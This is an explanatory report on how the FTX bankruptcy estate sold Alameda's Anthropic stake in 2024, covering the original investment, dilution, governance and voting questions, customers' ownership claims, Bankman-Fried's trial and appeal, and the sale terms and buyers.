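# The FTX bankruptcy estate's 2024 sale of its Anthropic shares

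## Bankman-Fried's investment and Anthropic's early funding

In 2021 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put $500 million into Anthropic, the artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic was then less than a year old and had nothing to sell. In 2024, after FTX had gone bankrupt, its managers sold a large block of Anthropic shares for about $1.34 billion over two sales, and the money helped to repay people who had lost money when FTX failed. The largest buyer was ATIC, a company owned by the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 revived the complaint that the managers had sold too early.

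The investment also tied Anthropic to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes risks from AI, and Bankman-Fried was for a time its most famous donor. How far his money made Anthropic a product of the movement depends on what he bought, how much of the early funding he provided, and how much say he got in the company.

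### FTX and its collapse

Bankman-Fried controlled two main businesses. FTX was an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency. Alameda Research was a trading firm whose venture arm, Alameda Research Ventures, bought stakes in young companies. Outside investors put $1.9 billion into FTX without insisting on a working board. Fortune (2022) reported that FTX's last directors were Bankman-Fried and two employees, and that they held no meetings.

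In November 2022, FTX customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the run exposed an $8 billion shortfall in their accounts, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. His mother, the law professor Barbara Fried, disputes part of this history in *Breaking My Silence* (Fried, 2026). She cites balance sheets from the days of the run that showed FTX was solvent, and objects that the new management disregarded them because they dated from her son's time in charge. Fried is not a neutral witness, but the dispute is real, since a firm can own more than it owes and still lack the cash to repay customers.

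The new management was John J. Ray III, a specialist in failed companies who had earlier run what was left of Enron. By Fried's account, he took control at 4:30 in the morning on 11 November 2022. FTX, Alameda and their affiliates filed for bankruptcy that day and on 14 November under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company reorganise or wind itself up under a court's supervision. The court valued customers' claims at cryptocurrency prices on the filing date, or petition date. Everything the companies owned became the estate, which Ray and his staff ran for the benefit of creditors. It held cash, cryptocurrency, real estate and many venture investments, including the one in Anthropic.

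### What Alameda bought

The contract behind the Anthropic shares was a variant of the SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity. Start-ups use SAFEs to raise money before setting a valuation. The investor pays up front for a promise of future shares, and owns no percentage of the company until it next sells shares at a fixed price. The company then uses the terms in the contract to calculate how many shares the investor's money buys, and issues them.

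Alameda's version was called an M-SAFE. *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), the contract for the estate's first sale, was issued by Clifton Bay Investments, the later name of Alameda Research Ventures. Among the documents governing the holding, it lists an M-SAFE and an M-SAFE purchase agreement, both dated 5 October 2021, and two amendments to the purchase agreement, dated 4 March and 27 April 2022. It does not expand the abbreviation. The M may stand for "modified", but that is a guess.

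The agreement defines the shares for sale as Anthropic's Series B preferred stock. Series B usually means a start-up's second big funding round, and preferred stock typically ranks ahead of ordinary shares if the company fails or is bought. Anthropic announced its Series B on 29 April 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding*, 2022), two days after the last amendment to Alameda's contract. Most likely, the M-SAFE converted into Series B shares in that round and the two sides adjusted the paperwork just beforehand.

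Some accounts date the investment to 2021 and others to 2022. This may be because Alameda signed the contract in October 2021 and Anthropic issued the shares, or at least announced the round, in April 2022. Accounts also differ on who invested. Anthropic named Bankman-Fried as the leader of the round, while Fortune (2025) described the money as FTX's. The legal holder was Alameda's venture arm, a separate company from the exchange, which mattered once FTX's customers began asking whose money had paid for the shares.

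### Dilution

The holding came to about 44.54 million shares, so Alameda paid about $11.23 per share. The number of shares stayed the same until the estate began to sell, but the stake fell from about 13.5% of Anthropic, a figure Grigera Naón takes from the *New York Times*, to 7.84% by January 2024. *Anthropic's S-1*, a page published by Augment, a marketplace for private shares, puts the estate's stake at roughly 8%.

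Nobody took shares away from Alameda. Anthropic issued new ones to other people, which is what investors mean by dilution. A holder's percentage is the number of shares held divided by the number that exist:

- at the start, 44.54 million ÷ 13.5% ≈ 330 million shares in all
- in January 2024, 44.54 million ÷ 7.84% ≈ 568 million shares in all

On these figures, Anthropic's share count grew by about 238 million, or 72%, in under two years. The totals are approximate because companies count shares in different ways (with or without employees' options, for instance), and the two percentages may not use the same count.

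One of the rounds that diluted Alameda's stake was the Series C, in which Anthropic raised $450 million by selling new shares to Spark Capital, Google, Salesforce Ventures and others. Every earlier holder who didn't buy more shares ended up with a smaller percentage of the company. Alameda had paid $11.23 a share, which valued Anthropic at about $3.7 billion. The estate's first buyers, in March 2024, paid just over $30 a share. The share price had therefore risen about 170%, while Alameda's percentage stake had shrunk by more than two fifths.

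### Who paid for the first two rounds

Anthropic announced its Series A on 28 May 2021 (Anthropic, 2021) and its Series B in spring 2022. It published the amount raised and the main investors for each round.

| Round | Amount | Leader | Other investors named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series A, May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt, "and others" |
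| Series B, April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | Caroline Ellison, Jim McClave, Nishad Singh, Jaan Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research |

The two rounds raised a total of $704 million. If all of Alameda's $500 million went into the Series B, as the class of its shares implies, it supplied 86% of that round and 71% of the two rounds combined. The share from Bankman-Fried's circle was probably a little higher, because Ellison, who ran Alameda, and Singh, a senior engineer at FTX, are also listed as investors in their own right. Anthropic gave no amounts for individuals. The other five named investors in the Series B put in about $80 million between them.

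This was an enormous sum for a company of around 40 people. Anthropic said that it would spend the money on "large-scale experimental infrastructure", which for an AI laboratory mostly means computing power. The round was important because it came a year before Google and the big venture funds arrived with the Series C, after which the early money soon looked small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total that Anthropic had raised by October 2026 at $141 billion, of which $500 million is about a third of one per cent. It is impossible to know whether another investor would have invested a comparable amount in 2022, but the names in the table suggest that Anthropic was then drawing on a narrow group, with Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research all appearing twice.

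### Three claims about effective altruist money

People who call Anthropic's early funding "effective altruist" may mean that the investors belonged to the movement, that they invested because they worried about AI, or that the movement gained control of the company through them. The evidence is good for membership, patchy for motive, and weak for control.

Effective altruism has no formal membership, so deciding which early investors belonged to it is partly a matter of judgement. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, clearly did. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the money behind Open Philanthropy, which Fortune calls one of the largest funders associated with the movement. Bankman-Fried clearly did too, since he presented his whole career as a way of making money to give away. Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, fits more loosely. He helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential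 Risk and the Future of Life Institute, which study threats to human survival, a concern that effective altruists share with many others. Schmidt, the former head of Google, was not part of the movement, so even the Series A did not come entirely from effective altruists.

The investors' motives are harder to establish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the time of the Series A that he was glad to have "investors that support us in this mission", but this is weak evidence because chief executives tend to praise new investors. Tallinn's years of giving to research on AI risk are better evidence that he supported the mission, and Moskovitz's philanthropy suggests the same about him.

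The evidence is mixed on whether concern about AI safety led Bankman-Fried to invest in Anthropic. Grigera Naón, citing the *New York Times*, writes that mutual acquaintances introduced him to Amodei soon after Amodei left OpenAI, and that the two shared a worry about powerful AI. Bankman-Fried also gave money to other efforts to reduce the danger. But Grigera Naón attributes his interest only "in part" to these connections. Around the same time, he was using customers' money for many other bets and for political donations meant to buy influence in Washington. He also made a potentially profitable investment through a venture arm when he could have made a grant. This doesn't rule out a safety motive, because he planned to give his fortune away and so had a charitable reason to want a large return, which would have led him to the same purchase as a profit motive.

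### Votes and control

Whether the investment gave Bankman-Fried any control over Anthropic depends on voting rights and board seats. Amodei has said in interviews since FTX's collapse that he saw enough warning signs in Bankman-Fried to keep him off the board and give him nonvoting shares. By then the fraud was public and Amodei had good reason to stress his own caution, so a document confirming his account would help.

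The estate's sale agreement identifies the shares as Series B preferred stock but doesn't specify whether they carry voting rights. Buyers had to take on the seller's obligations under a voting agreement dated 30 January 2024. This is only weak evidence that the shares carry voting rights, because start-ups also use such agreements to make shareholders go along with a sale of the company, and that duty can bind holders who have no vote on anything else.

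Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the charter it files with the state of Delaware, provides slightly better evidence. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a post from the AI Lab Watch project, reproduces passages that distinguish "Non-Voting Preferred Stock" from preferred stock with a general vote, so a non-voting class existed by 2024. A later comment on the post says that some Series C shares carry votes and others do not, and that public information doesn't show which investors hold which. If Anthropic divided its Series B in the same way, we can't tell from the label on Alameda's shares whether they carried votes. The passages are consistent with Amodei's account but do not prove it.

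Even with full votes, 13.5% would not have given Bankman-Fried control. The votes could have mattered in a narrower way. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, whose job is to hold it to its public mission. As Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) sets out, the trust was to choose one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Stockholders could alter the trust by either of two routes, each of which also needed the approval of at least 75% of the board. Until November 2025 the thresholds were these:

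- a majority of the founders' voting shares, a majority of the Series A shares, and a majority of all other voting preferred shares; or
- 75% of all the votes in the company, leaving out the trust's own.

After that date, the first route required 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred, and the second required 85% of all votes. If FTX's 44.54 million shares carried votes, they could have had real influence among the "other voting preferred". Ray would have cast those votes for FTX's creditors from November 2022, and they would have passed to the buyers of the shares from 2024.

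These rules also gave the Series A investors a say as a class, although they had paid only $124 million. Alameda's $500 million counted at most as part of a general pool. If any effective altruist money bought formal influence, it was what Tallinn, Moskovitz and their fellow investors put in during 2021. Even that influence was limited, because the second route bypassed them and some holders in the class had no tie to effective altruism.

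People from the effective altruism movement held positions at Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on the board until 2024. The trust's first five trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Zach Robinson, who was then running one of the movement's central charities. These positions are better evidence of influence than any shareholding, but they don't show control, because one director could not outvote the others and the trust's first appointment to the board, in 2024, was Jay Kreps, a software executive.

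Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, describes a structure in which the trust elects a majority of the board and a single special share gives a company belonging to the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and wants stronger safety measures, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He adds that the trust looks like a sound governance body but "not an AI safety body". He finds too little of the safety movement in Anthropic's controls, which is roughly the reverse of the usual complaint.

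### Anthropic's distance from the movement

Anthropic's leaders play down the company's connection to effective altruism. Neither of the early funding announcements mentions the movement, and the 2021 announcement describes Tallinn only as a technology investor and co-founder of Skype. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it somewhat outdated.

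Critics find this hard to reconcile with her personal ties. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy and once shared a home with Dario Amodei. Anthropic has since hired him to work on AI safety, and Fortune reported that he had close connections with both Amodei siblings long before he joined. These ties make "distance" an odd word for the relationship, though they don't show that the company takes direction from the movement. They also suggest that the movement's influence, if any, is more likely to be found in friendships and hiring than in shareholdings.

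Bass (2026), a hostile critic posting on social media, alleges that Moskovitz, an early investor, placed Anthropic stock now worth more than $7 billion in his foundation, Good Ventures. He says the foundation is the main funder of a network of AI safety groups, including METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He concludes that METR cannot judge Anthropic independently because its funders' wealth depends on the company's value.

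These figures are Bass's own and need checking against the foundation's accounts. If they are right, he has found a conflict of interest that METR and its funders ought to disclose. He overstates the case by putting METR "on Anthropic's payroll", because a foundation can own shares in a company and make grants without the company having any say in them. His argument is also about where the money from Anthropic's success goes, so it has little bearing on who controlled the company at the start. It does not involve Bankman-Fried's stake, because the estate had sold those shares to other investors two years before Bass wrote.

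## Whether the shares belonged to FTX's customers

The Anthropic shares passed to the estate because Alameda's venture arm was their legal holder. Some FTX customers believed that the shares were theirs because Alameda had bought them with customer deposits, and that Ray had no right to divide the proceeds among all of FTX's creditors.

### Owning and being owed

When a company goes bankrupt, property it was only holding for someone else goes back to the owner before creditors divide what the company owned. If a restaurant goes bankrupt, for example, a customer who left a coat in its cloakroom still owns the coat, so the creditors can't sell it. But a customer who paid a deposit for a wedding party has only a claim to money, and is a creditor like the restaurant's landlord and suppliers.

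No FTX customer had ever deposited Anthropic shares, so customers claiming the shares had to show that their money had bought them. They could seek a constructive trust, a remedy in which a court treats property bought with someone's misused money as held for that person. The court imposes the trust after the fact, and the victim has to prove the link by tracing, which means following the money through each account to the property it bought. A victim who succeeds gets the property itself, including any rise in its value.

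If customers' money paid the whole price of the shares, those customers had a claim as creditors for the $500 million that Alameda took. As owners of the shares, they could have claimed the full $1.34 billion from the two sales, which was $840 million more, and Alameda's lenders would have had no claim to any of that money.

### The customers' argument

To win, the customers had to show that their deposits remained their property, that Alameda bought the shares with them, that the money could be traced, and that the shares therefore belonged to customers alone.

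Customers had good grounds for saying that their deposits remained theirs. FTX's terms of service told them that they kept title to their digital assets, and Bankman-Fried publicly promised that FTX did not invest those assets. The appeal court's ruling on his conviction, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), recounts testimony from FTX's co-founder Gary Wang that customers had never agreed to Alameda's use of their money. But some customers had opted into margin trading, in which users borrow to trade and other users' assets can fund the loans. The ruling rejects this as a defence to fraud because nobody had agreed to a transfer to Alameda under false pretences. It is a better objection to the customers' claim of ownership, since anyone who lends out an asset usually exchanges it for a promise of repayment. The Delaware bankruptcy court, which supervised the estate, described customers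 as having filed millions of claims "seeking to recover the value" of cryptocurrency that the companies held. Courts describe creditors this way, but the description doesn't settle who owned any particular asset.

The next step was to show that customers' money had paid for the shares. Wang testified that some money customers thought they were sending to FTX "went into Alameda's bank account instead". Alameda could also draw on a $65 billion line of credit from the exchange. But Alameda had its own trading profits and outside loans, either of which could have covered a $500 million payment.

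When an account mixes customers' money with the company's own, the customers' claim to what it bought depends on how a court traces the money. Suppose, with invented figures, that Alameda's account held $600 million of customers' money and $400 million of its own on the day it paid Anthropic $500 million. If the court presumes that a wrongdoer spends his own money first, customers paid for a fifth of the shares. If it divides the payment in proportion, they paid for three fifths. If it lets victims choose which purchases to claim, they can claim all the shares. Courts have used versions of all three rules. They also tend to hold that once an account runs down to nothing, the earlier victims' money is gone, and later deposits from other people don't replace it.

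The date of payment therefore matters. Alameda signed its contract with Anthropic in October 2021, but prosecutors dated the investment to April 2022, and the state of the account may have been quite different on the two dates. Loans also complicate the customers' claim. Caroline Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay Alameda's lenders with customers' money. If Alameda bought the shares with a lender's money and later repaid the lender with customers' money, the customers bore the cost even though their money didn't buy the shares. A court that insists on strict tracing could then reject their claim to the shares.

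Even if the customers could prove all this, it would be hard to justify giving the shares to them alone. The usual reason for giving a victim the profit is that the wrongdoer shouldn't keep it, but Bankman-Fried was not going to keep anything. The customers were competing with his companies' other creditors, some of whom he had also deceived. Ellison testified that she sent a lender a false balance sheet on his instructions.

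The claim could also divide the customers. Alameda spent money on both Anthropic shares and political donations. It would be odd for one depositor to collect a large profit and another nothing because their money had left the account on different days. The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Cunningham v. Brown* (1924), where some of Charles Ponzi's victims had got their money back from his mixed account shortly before his bankruptcy. The court made them return it, because they could not show that the money was theirs and all the victims had an equal claim to fair treatment.

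The customers' best answer is that lenders and investors chose to take a risk on Bankman-Fried's businesses, while customers only chose a place to keep and trade their assets. This is a strong reason to pay customers as a group before the others, but a weaker reason to give them one especially profitable investment. A repayment plan can put customers first without deciding who owned which assets.

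### The hearing of 22 February 2024

When the estate asked the court for permission to sell the shares, customers objected, claiming that embezzled funds had paid for them, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Approves FTX Proposal to Sell Stake in Anthropic*, which relays a Reuters report. Their lawyer was David Adler, whose firm, McCarter, says he represented four former customers, very few compared with the millions of claims in the bankruptcy.

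Andy Dietderich, a lawyer for FTX, told the court that the estate was selling the shares like everything else and "putting the money in the bank", BTW Media reported. That was part of the problem for Adler's clients, because the FTX companies shared a master account that also held money from other sources. If the proceeds went into it without any safeguard, customers who had traced their deposits into the shares would have had to trace them again through another mixed account.

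The two sides settled this by adding wording to the order. McCarter explains that, under this wording, property interests in the sale proceeds attached to the selling company's interest in the master account. Anyone who had owned part of the shares would therefore own a matching part of the cash. The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic* reported that Judge John Dorsey then approved the motion to sell. The compromise preserved whatever rights the customers had without conceding that they had any, so the estate gave up little. It also let the sale go ahead while Anthropic's shares were in demand.

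No court appears to have decided afterwards who had owned the shares. In October 2023, the estate's managers had announced a proposed settlement of the wider dispute over customers' property. The repayment plan that Dorsey confirmed a year later treated customers as creditors and paid them based on the dollar value of their accounts. Adler's wording preserved the ownership claim, but there is no sign that anyone used it to win the gains on the shares for customers alone.

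### Anthropic at the criminal trial

During Bankman-Fried's trial in the autumn of 2023, prosecutors told the judge, Lewis Kaplan, in a letter dated 8 October that they expected to show that Bankman-Fried had used FTX customer deposits to fund the $500 million Anthropic investment (*United States v. Samuel Bankman-Fried*, 2023). They later called Peter Easton, an accounting professor, who testified that customers' money had gone into investments, real estate and political donations. In summarizing the evidence, Parker also wrote that customers' money had paid for investments, but did not single out Anthropic.

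Even good evidence on this point would not have settled who owned the shares. To convict Bankman-Fried on all seven counts, the jury had to find that he took part in schemes to get money by deceit, but it didn't have to decide how much of the $500 million belonged to customers, or which customers they were. A bankruptcy court would have had to decide both before handing over the shares.

Most of the argument about Anthropic at the trial was about how much the shares were now worth. The press had reported that the company was seeking money from Amazon, Google and others at a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion. Prosecutors understood that the defence might bring this up, and asked Kaplan to forbid it. They argued that the figure could only be used to suggest that customers would get their money back, which had no bearing on whether Bankman-Fried had stolen it. They also called such valuations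 highly speculative, and pointed out that investors had valued FTX at about $32 billion in 2022, before its shares became worthless.

Bankman-Fried's lawyers replied two days later. According to The Block, they argued that prosecutors had repeatedly described Alameda's investments as "risky" and "losing money", and that the rise in Anthropic's value was a fair answer to this and relevant to his good faith. They also linked the rise to Ellison's testimony about how he weighed possible gains against losses, according to Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment*. Kaplan sided with the prosecutors in an order that CoinGape's *Judge Signs Major Order In Sam Bankman-Fried Lawsuit* dates to 16 October. Parker reports that he considered nothing that happened after the money was taken relevant, because the charge was misappropriation.

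The excluded evidence was also fairly weak. At a valuation of $30 billion, the 7.84% stake that the estate reported a few months later would have been worth about $2.4 billion, less than a third of the $8 billion missing from customers' accounts. And the later success of one investment is poor evidence of what Bankman-Fried believed when he made it.

### Why a profit doesn't undo the taking

From the moment their money went to Alameda, FTX's customers were without it and carried a risk they hadn't agreed to. They learned of the risk only when they tried to withdraw and couldn't. Their position was like that of a shop owner whose cashier takes $100 from the till on Friday, bets it on a horse, wins, and puts $100 back on Monday. The owner has the money again, but went without it over the weekend and would have borne the loss if the horse had lost.

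Kaplan made much the same point when he sentenced Bankman-Fried on 28 March 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Bankman-Fried told the court that victims should get back their assets at current values, that "there are enough assets there", and that there always had been. Kaplan called the claim that everyone would be paid in full misleading, logically flawed and speculative. He compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who gambles his loot in Las Vegas, wins, and expects a shorter sentence for repaying his victims out of the winnings.

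Bankman-Fried's own testimony casts doubt on the claim that there was always enough. He said that Alameda's net assets fell during the crash from nearly $10 billion to slightly above zero. That left almost no margin for error, and many of the assets were cryptocurrencies that Alameda could not have sold in bulk at the quoted price.

Bankman-Fried's defenders have a better argument about the fairness of his trial. Ayres and Donohue (2024), two law professors, argue that the $8 billion was a temporary shortage of cash, not a loss, and that Kaplan barred the defence from showing that FTX was solvent. His appeal lawyer, Alexandra Shapiro, wrote in her brief, quoted by Blockworks, that the court nonetheless let the government offer evidence of loss. If repayment is irrelevant, neither side should be allowed to offer evidence about it. A jury that hears that billions are gone, but not that much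 of the money may come back, could well judge the defendant more harshly. Prosecutors had told Kaplan that they would offer no evidence of what victims would finally lose, so the dispute is partly over whether they kept to this.

### The appeal

The appeal court upheld the conviction and the 25-year sentence on 12 June 2026. It relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision about a contractor that lied to win public painting work in Philadelphia. Under that decision, a person who uses an important lie to get someone's money commits fraud even if he doesn't intend to leave the victim poorer. Parker concludes that customers were defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried moved their money to Alameda, and that any later rise in the value of what he bought with it is irrelevant. He also notes that Bankman-Fried did tell the jury he had believed Alameda could repay.

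The defence's best point was its complaint about one-sided evidence. Parker assumes, without deciding, that Kaplan let prosecutors go too far, but finds that this made no difference because the case against Bankman-Fried was overwhelming. Parker also acknowledges that many victims may be fully compensated, but upholds an order that Bankman-Fried forfeit $11.02 billion because the law measures forfeiture by what the offender gained.

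Kaplan had separately refused Bankman-Fried a new trial in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). On 10 September Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he asks the Court to decide whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in this kind of fraud trial and whether the forfeiture is unconstitutional. Jeffrey Fisher, a Supreme Court lawyer quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026), argued that evidence of loss is "distracting and prejudicial" when the government's own theory makes loss irrelevant.

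The Supreme Court does not appear to have acted on the petition by early December 2026. It takes very few of the cases it receives, and in June White called Bankman-Fried's chances slim in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*. Bankman-Fried has also applied for a presidential pardon, though of a kind that takes effect only after he has served his sentence.

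## How the shares were sold, and to whom

The estate sold its Anthropic shares under Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a bankrupt company sell property outside its everyday business after giving notice and getting court approval. The property can be a single office lease or almost everything the company owns, which in *In re 23andMe Holding Co.* (Bankr. E.D. Mo.) included customers' genetic data. Judges mostly ask whether the managers have a sound business reason for selling and whether the process is honest, and don't try to predict what the property might sell for years later.

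A Section 363 sale can also pass property to the buyer "free and clear", meaning that other people's claims on the property don't follow it. If a bankrupt taxi firm sells a cab with a bank lien on it, the buyer gets the cab without the lien, and the bank's claim moves to the money from the sale. This mattered for the Anthropic shares because some FTX customers claimed to own them. In an ordinary sale, buyers would have had to worry about being sued over the shares years later, and would have paid less or stayed away. Buyers could also ask the judge to find that they had acted in good faith. That finding stops an appeal from undoing a completed sale unless a court has first put the sale on hold.

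### From a stalled attempt to a court order

The estate first tried to sell the shares in 2023, but the attempt stalled in June because bidders needed more time for due diligence, according to FinanceFeeds' *FTX cleared to sell $1 billion stake in AI outfit Anthropic*. The delay benefited creditors, though only by luck if slow bidders were the real reason for it. FinanceFeeds reports that the stake doubled in value to $1 billion after Anthropic released its Claude 2 model in July, and the valuations reported during Bankman-Fried's trial that October implied it was worth even more.

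Ray's team tried again in early February 2024. The Block reported that the team asked for permission to sell by auction or private sale, and for a shortened timetable so that Judge Dorsey could hear the request on 22 February. The team blacked out its reference price, since a bidder who knows a seller's target has little reason to offer much more.

The estate wanted to be free to sell the shares in portions, at "optimal and appropriate" times following Anthropic's own fundraising, according to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*. A new funding round sets a current price and may leave some investors wanting more shares than they got. But only the estate's second argument, quoted by The Block, explains the rush to a hearing. It argued that shares in young AI companies were volatile and that it might have little time to act while demand was high.

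Dorsey approved the request at the hearing and signed the written order on 29 February. The order set out the procedures for selling the shares, but each sale still needed its own notice, a period for objections and a final order. The estate signed its first agreement on 22 March, and objections were due by 1 April, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*.

### The terms of the March agreement

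Clifton Bay Investments signed a contract with 24 buyers to sell 29,465,891 shares, about two thirds of the holding, at $30.0045 each, for a total of $884.1 million. There is no explanation in the contract for that exact price. Most buyers seem to have picked a round sum of money and divided it by the price, which would explain the uneven numbers of shares. ATIC's 16,664,167 shares, for example, cost $1.25 less than $500 million. The price per share was the same for every buyer, from ATIC, the largest, to the smallest, which spent $1 million.

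The buyers had committed to the purchase, but the estate could keep looking for better offers until the court approved the sale. If a new bidder offered more than $30.0045 a share, the estate could sell it shares already promised to others, taking them first from the buyers paying the least. The estate had to notify the affected buyers in writing, and they could respond by raising their own price.

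If a new bidder had offered $31 a share for 3 million shares, each of the 24 buyers would have lost about a tenth of its order, because all were paying the same price. ATIC would have lost about 1.7 million shares. If ATIC had raised its price to $31, only the other 23 buyers' orders would have been cut. The estate could instead have supplied the new bidder from the 15 million shares it had not yet sold. Ten weeks later it sold those shares at the same price, so it seems that no one had made a sizable higher bid.

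The estate could also cancel the contract if its board decided that going ahead might conflict with its duties to creditors, and it would have owed the buyers nothing for cancelling on these grounds. Until the last purchase closed, it could pursue any deal that it judged would bring in more. The buyers had no matching right, although either side could drop a purchase that had not closed by 20 July. If Anthropic's value had jumped in April, Ray could have cancelled the contract and started a new sale. Bankrupt sellers often get one-sided terms like these.

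Buyers also took the shares "as is". They accepted that the estate might know things about Anthropic that they didn't, and gave up the right to sue over it.

### The second sale and the price

The estate filed its second sale on 31 May 2024, for $452.2 million, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* (2024). The $800 million in that headline is roughly the profit on the investment, not the total proceeds. The second sale covered the remaining shares, about 15.07 million. G Squared, a venture capital firm, bought 4.5 million of them for about $135 million, Bitcoinist reported, and more than 20 other funds bought the rest.

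At $30.0045 a share, and with about 568 million shares, Anthropic was valued at about $17 billion. Around the same time, Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* cited a *New York Times* report of a $15 billion valuation, or roughly $26.40 a share on the same share count. CryptoRank gave a valuation of $18.4 billion (roughly $32.40 a share), close to the $18 billion that others had reported in December 2023.

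The estate received $1.34 billion for a holding worth $1.18 billion at the lower valuation and $1.44 billion at the higher one, so it sold for about 14% more than the lower figure and 7% less than the higher. The comparison is rough, because reported valuations may or may not include the cash a company has just raised. But buyers usually want a discount on shares they can't easily resell, and 7% would be a small one. The estate got a fair price, given the information available in the spring of 2024.

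In its February request, the estate had presented the freedom to sell at different times as a way to raise more money. However, the price in May was the same as in March, so the estate got nothing extra for selling in two stages.

### The March buyers

| Buyer | Shares | Paid | Share of March sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATIC (Mubadala) | 16,664,167 | $500.0 million | 56.6% |
| Jane Street | 3,332,833 | $100.0 million | 11.3% |
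| Fidelity funds | 1,499,775 | $45.0 million | 5.1% |
| Two Forge funds | 1,026,013 | $30.8 million | 3.5% |
| HOF Capital | 999,850 | $30.0 million | 3.4% |
| Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network, Nathan Cummings Foundation | 249,961 | $7.5 million | 0.8% |
| Fifteen others | 5,693,292 | $170.8 million | 19.3% |

The largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment Company (ATIC), bought about 2.9% of Anthropic. CoinDesk (2024) describes ATIC as a technology investment company wholly owned by Mubadala, the sovereign wealth fund of Abu Dhabi, one of the United Arab Emirates. Mubadala invests the Abu Dhabi government's money, so the government was indirectly the buyer.

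Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried worked before he founded Alameda, paid $100 million for shares in March. Even if it had also bought every share in the second sale that G Squared didn't, it would have spent about $417 million in total. In November 2026 Grigera Naón wrote in Fortune that Jane Street had spent $1.34 billion on Anthropic shares in the bankruptcy, but that is the total all the buyers paid in both sales.

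Fidelity bought its shares for six mutual funds, three of them Canadian, so some ordinary savers came to own a small part of Bankman-Fried's investment. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* put this purchase at $50 million, but the number of shares implies $45 million. The other buyers were mostly small venture firms and pooled funds. One man, Craig Falls, bought $20 million of shares in his own name.

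### Anthropic's say over the buyers

The March contract removed other people's claims on the shares but kept "permitted encumbrances", which included any limits on transfer in Anthropic's own documents. Each buyer agreed to be bound by those documents as if it were an original party to them. The papers for each purchase also included Anthropic's consent to the transfer and to the buyer becoming a shareholder. The estate could choose a buyer, but it apparently needed Anthropic's agreement to complete the sale.

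Anthropic (2026) has since stated that any transfer of its common or preferred stock without its board's approval is void under its bylaws. It also bars its stock from being acquired by special purpose vehicles, which are companies set up to pool investors' money and hold one investment.

Five of the 24 buyers on the March 2024 list had "Anthropic" in their names, including two funds run by Hiive, a marketplace for private shares. Forge, another such marketplace, had two more funds on the list. Yet both Hiive and Forge were among the unauthorized platforms that Anthropic named in May 2026 (Quartz, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* reports that the two companies said they only handle transfers the issuer has approved, and that Forge asked Anthropic to remove its name. Anthropic's page now names only Unicorns Exchange, though Anthropic warns there that removing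 a name doesn't amount to approval.

Anthropic may have tightened its policy after 2024, or made an exception for a court-supervised sale. Either way, the 2026 warning is unlikely to threaten the shares that these funds bought from the estate, because Anthropic's consent was part of the deal. Axios notes that under Delaware law a company can't simply impose new transfer limits on shares that people already hold. Investors in the funds are in a weaker position than the funds, because they own part of a fund and are not Anthropic shareholders.

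### Saudi Arabia and other Gulf investors

On the day the estate signed the March agreement, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabian money. Anthropic's executives had cited national security, according to an unnamed source. Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds* also attributed the decision to Anthropic. The Block first repeated CNBC's report accurately, but a later article there said that FTX had ruled out the Saudis. This looks like a mistake, because the estate had a duty to get the most for its creditors and so had every reason to welcome another rich bidder.

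The report is plausible, but it rests on anonymous sources. Anthropic could have kept out Saudi buyers by withholding its consent. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, again following CNBC, adds that the founders could reject investors although they took no part in the sale process. No buyer on the March list is evidently Saudi, but this is weak confirmation because the list doesn't identify the people behind the pooled funds. The contract has no clause about nationality.

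Anthropic turned away Saudi Arabia but, as CryptoRank noted at the time, did not plan to oppose money from the United Arab Emirates, another Gulf monarchy. None of the accounts of CNBC's report explains why national security, if that was the reason, would rule out one and not the other. The exclusion may have cost creditors money by removing a potential bidder, though no one has shown that a Saudi fund would have paid more than $30.0045 a share.

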